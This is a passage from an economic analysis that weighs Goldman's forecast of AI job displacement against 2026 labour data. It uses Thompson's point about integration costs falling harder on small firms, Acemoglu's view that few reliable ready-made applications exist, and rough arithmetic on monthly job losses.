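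Thompson points out that even a capable AI system needs the right information and has to cost less than the workers it replaces, which supports Goldman's argument that the effects will take time. Suppose it costs $500,000 to connect an AI system to an insurer's records and check that it works. That is $2,500 per clerk for a company with 200 claims clerks, but $125,000 per clerk for an agency with four.

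This is why Thompson expects large businesses to automate before small ones, and why some tasks may never be worth automating. The difference in adoption between large and small establishments fits his account. Acemoglu similarly thinks that most companies need reliable, ready-made applications, which he compares to an AI version of Microsoft Office, and that few exist outside programming. He expects somewhat more layoffs or slower hiring in 2027.

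The delay may be shorter than with earlier technologies, because AI can write much of the software that connects it to a company's systems. Thompson also compares AI's progress to a rising tide that workers can see coming, rather than a wave that crashes over them, but he acknowledges that a tide can rise fast.

Goldman's multiplier of 0.6 allows a rough comparison of current losses with the forecast. If AI displaces 25,000 workers a month, that is 300,000 a year, or 0.18% of a workforce of 167 million. Dividing by the multiplier implies that AI is raising productivity by 0.3% a year. That matches the contribution to growth that Goldman forecast from 2027 and is a fifth of the 1.5% a year it expects during the main period of adoption. Peng's 25,000 is not actually a count of displaced workers, but the comparison suggests that losses this small are compatible with the 9% estimate.

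The 2026 labor data are as compatible with a much lower number as with Goldman's forecast of 15 million. If losses stayed at 25,000 jobs a month for ten years, AI would displace 3 million workers, or 1.8%. If AI adoption continued at the pace of the past six months, half of US workplaces would be using AI by early 2029. If companies were still eliminating only about 25,000 jobs a month then, and the economy had been through both a recession and a period of growth, Goldman's forecast would be hard to defend.
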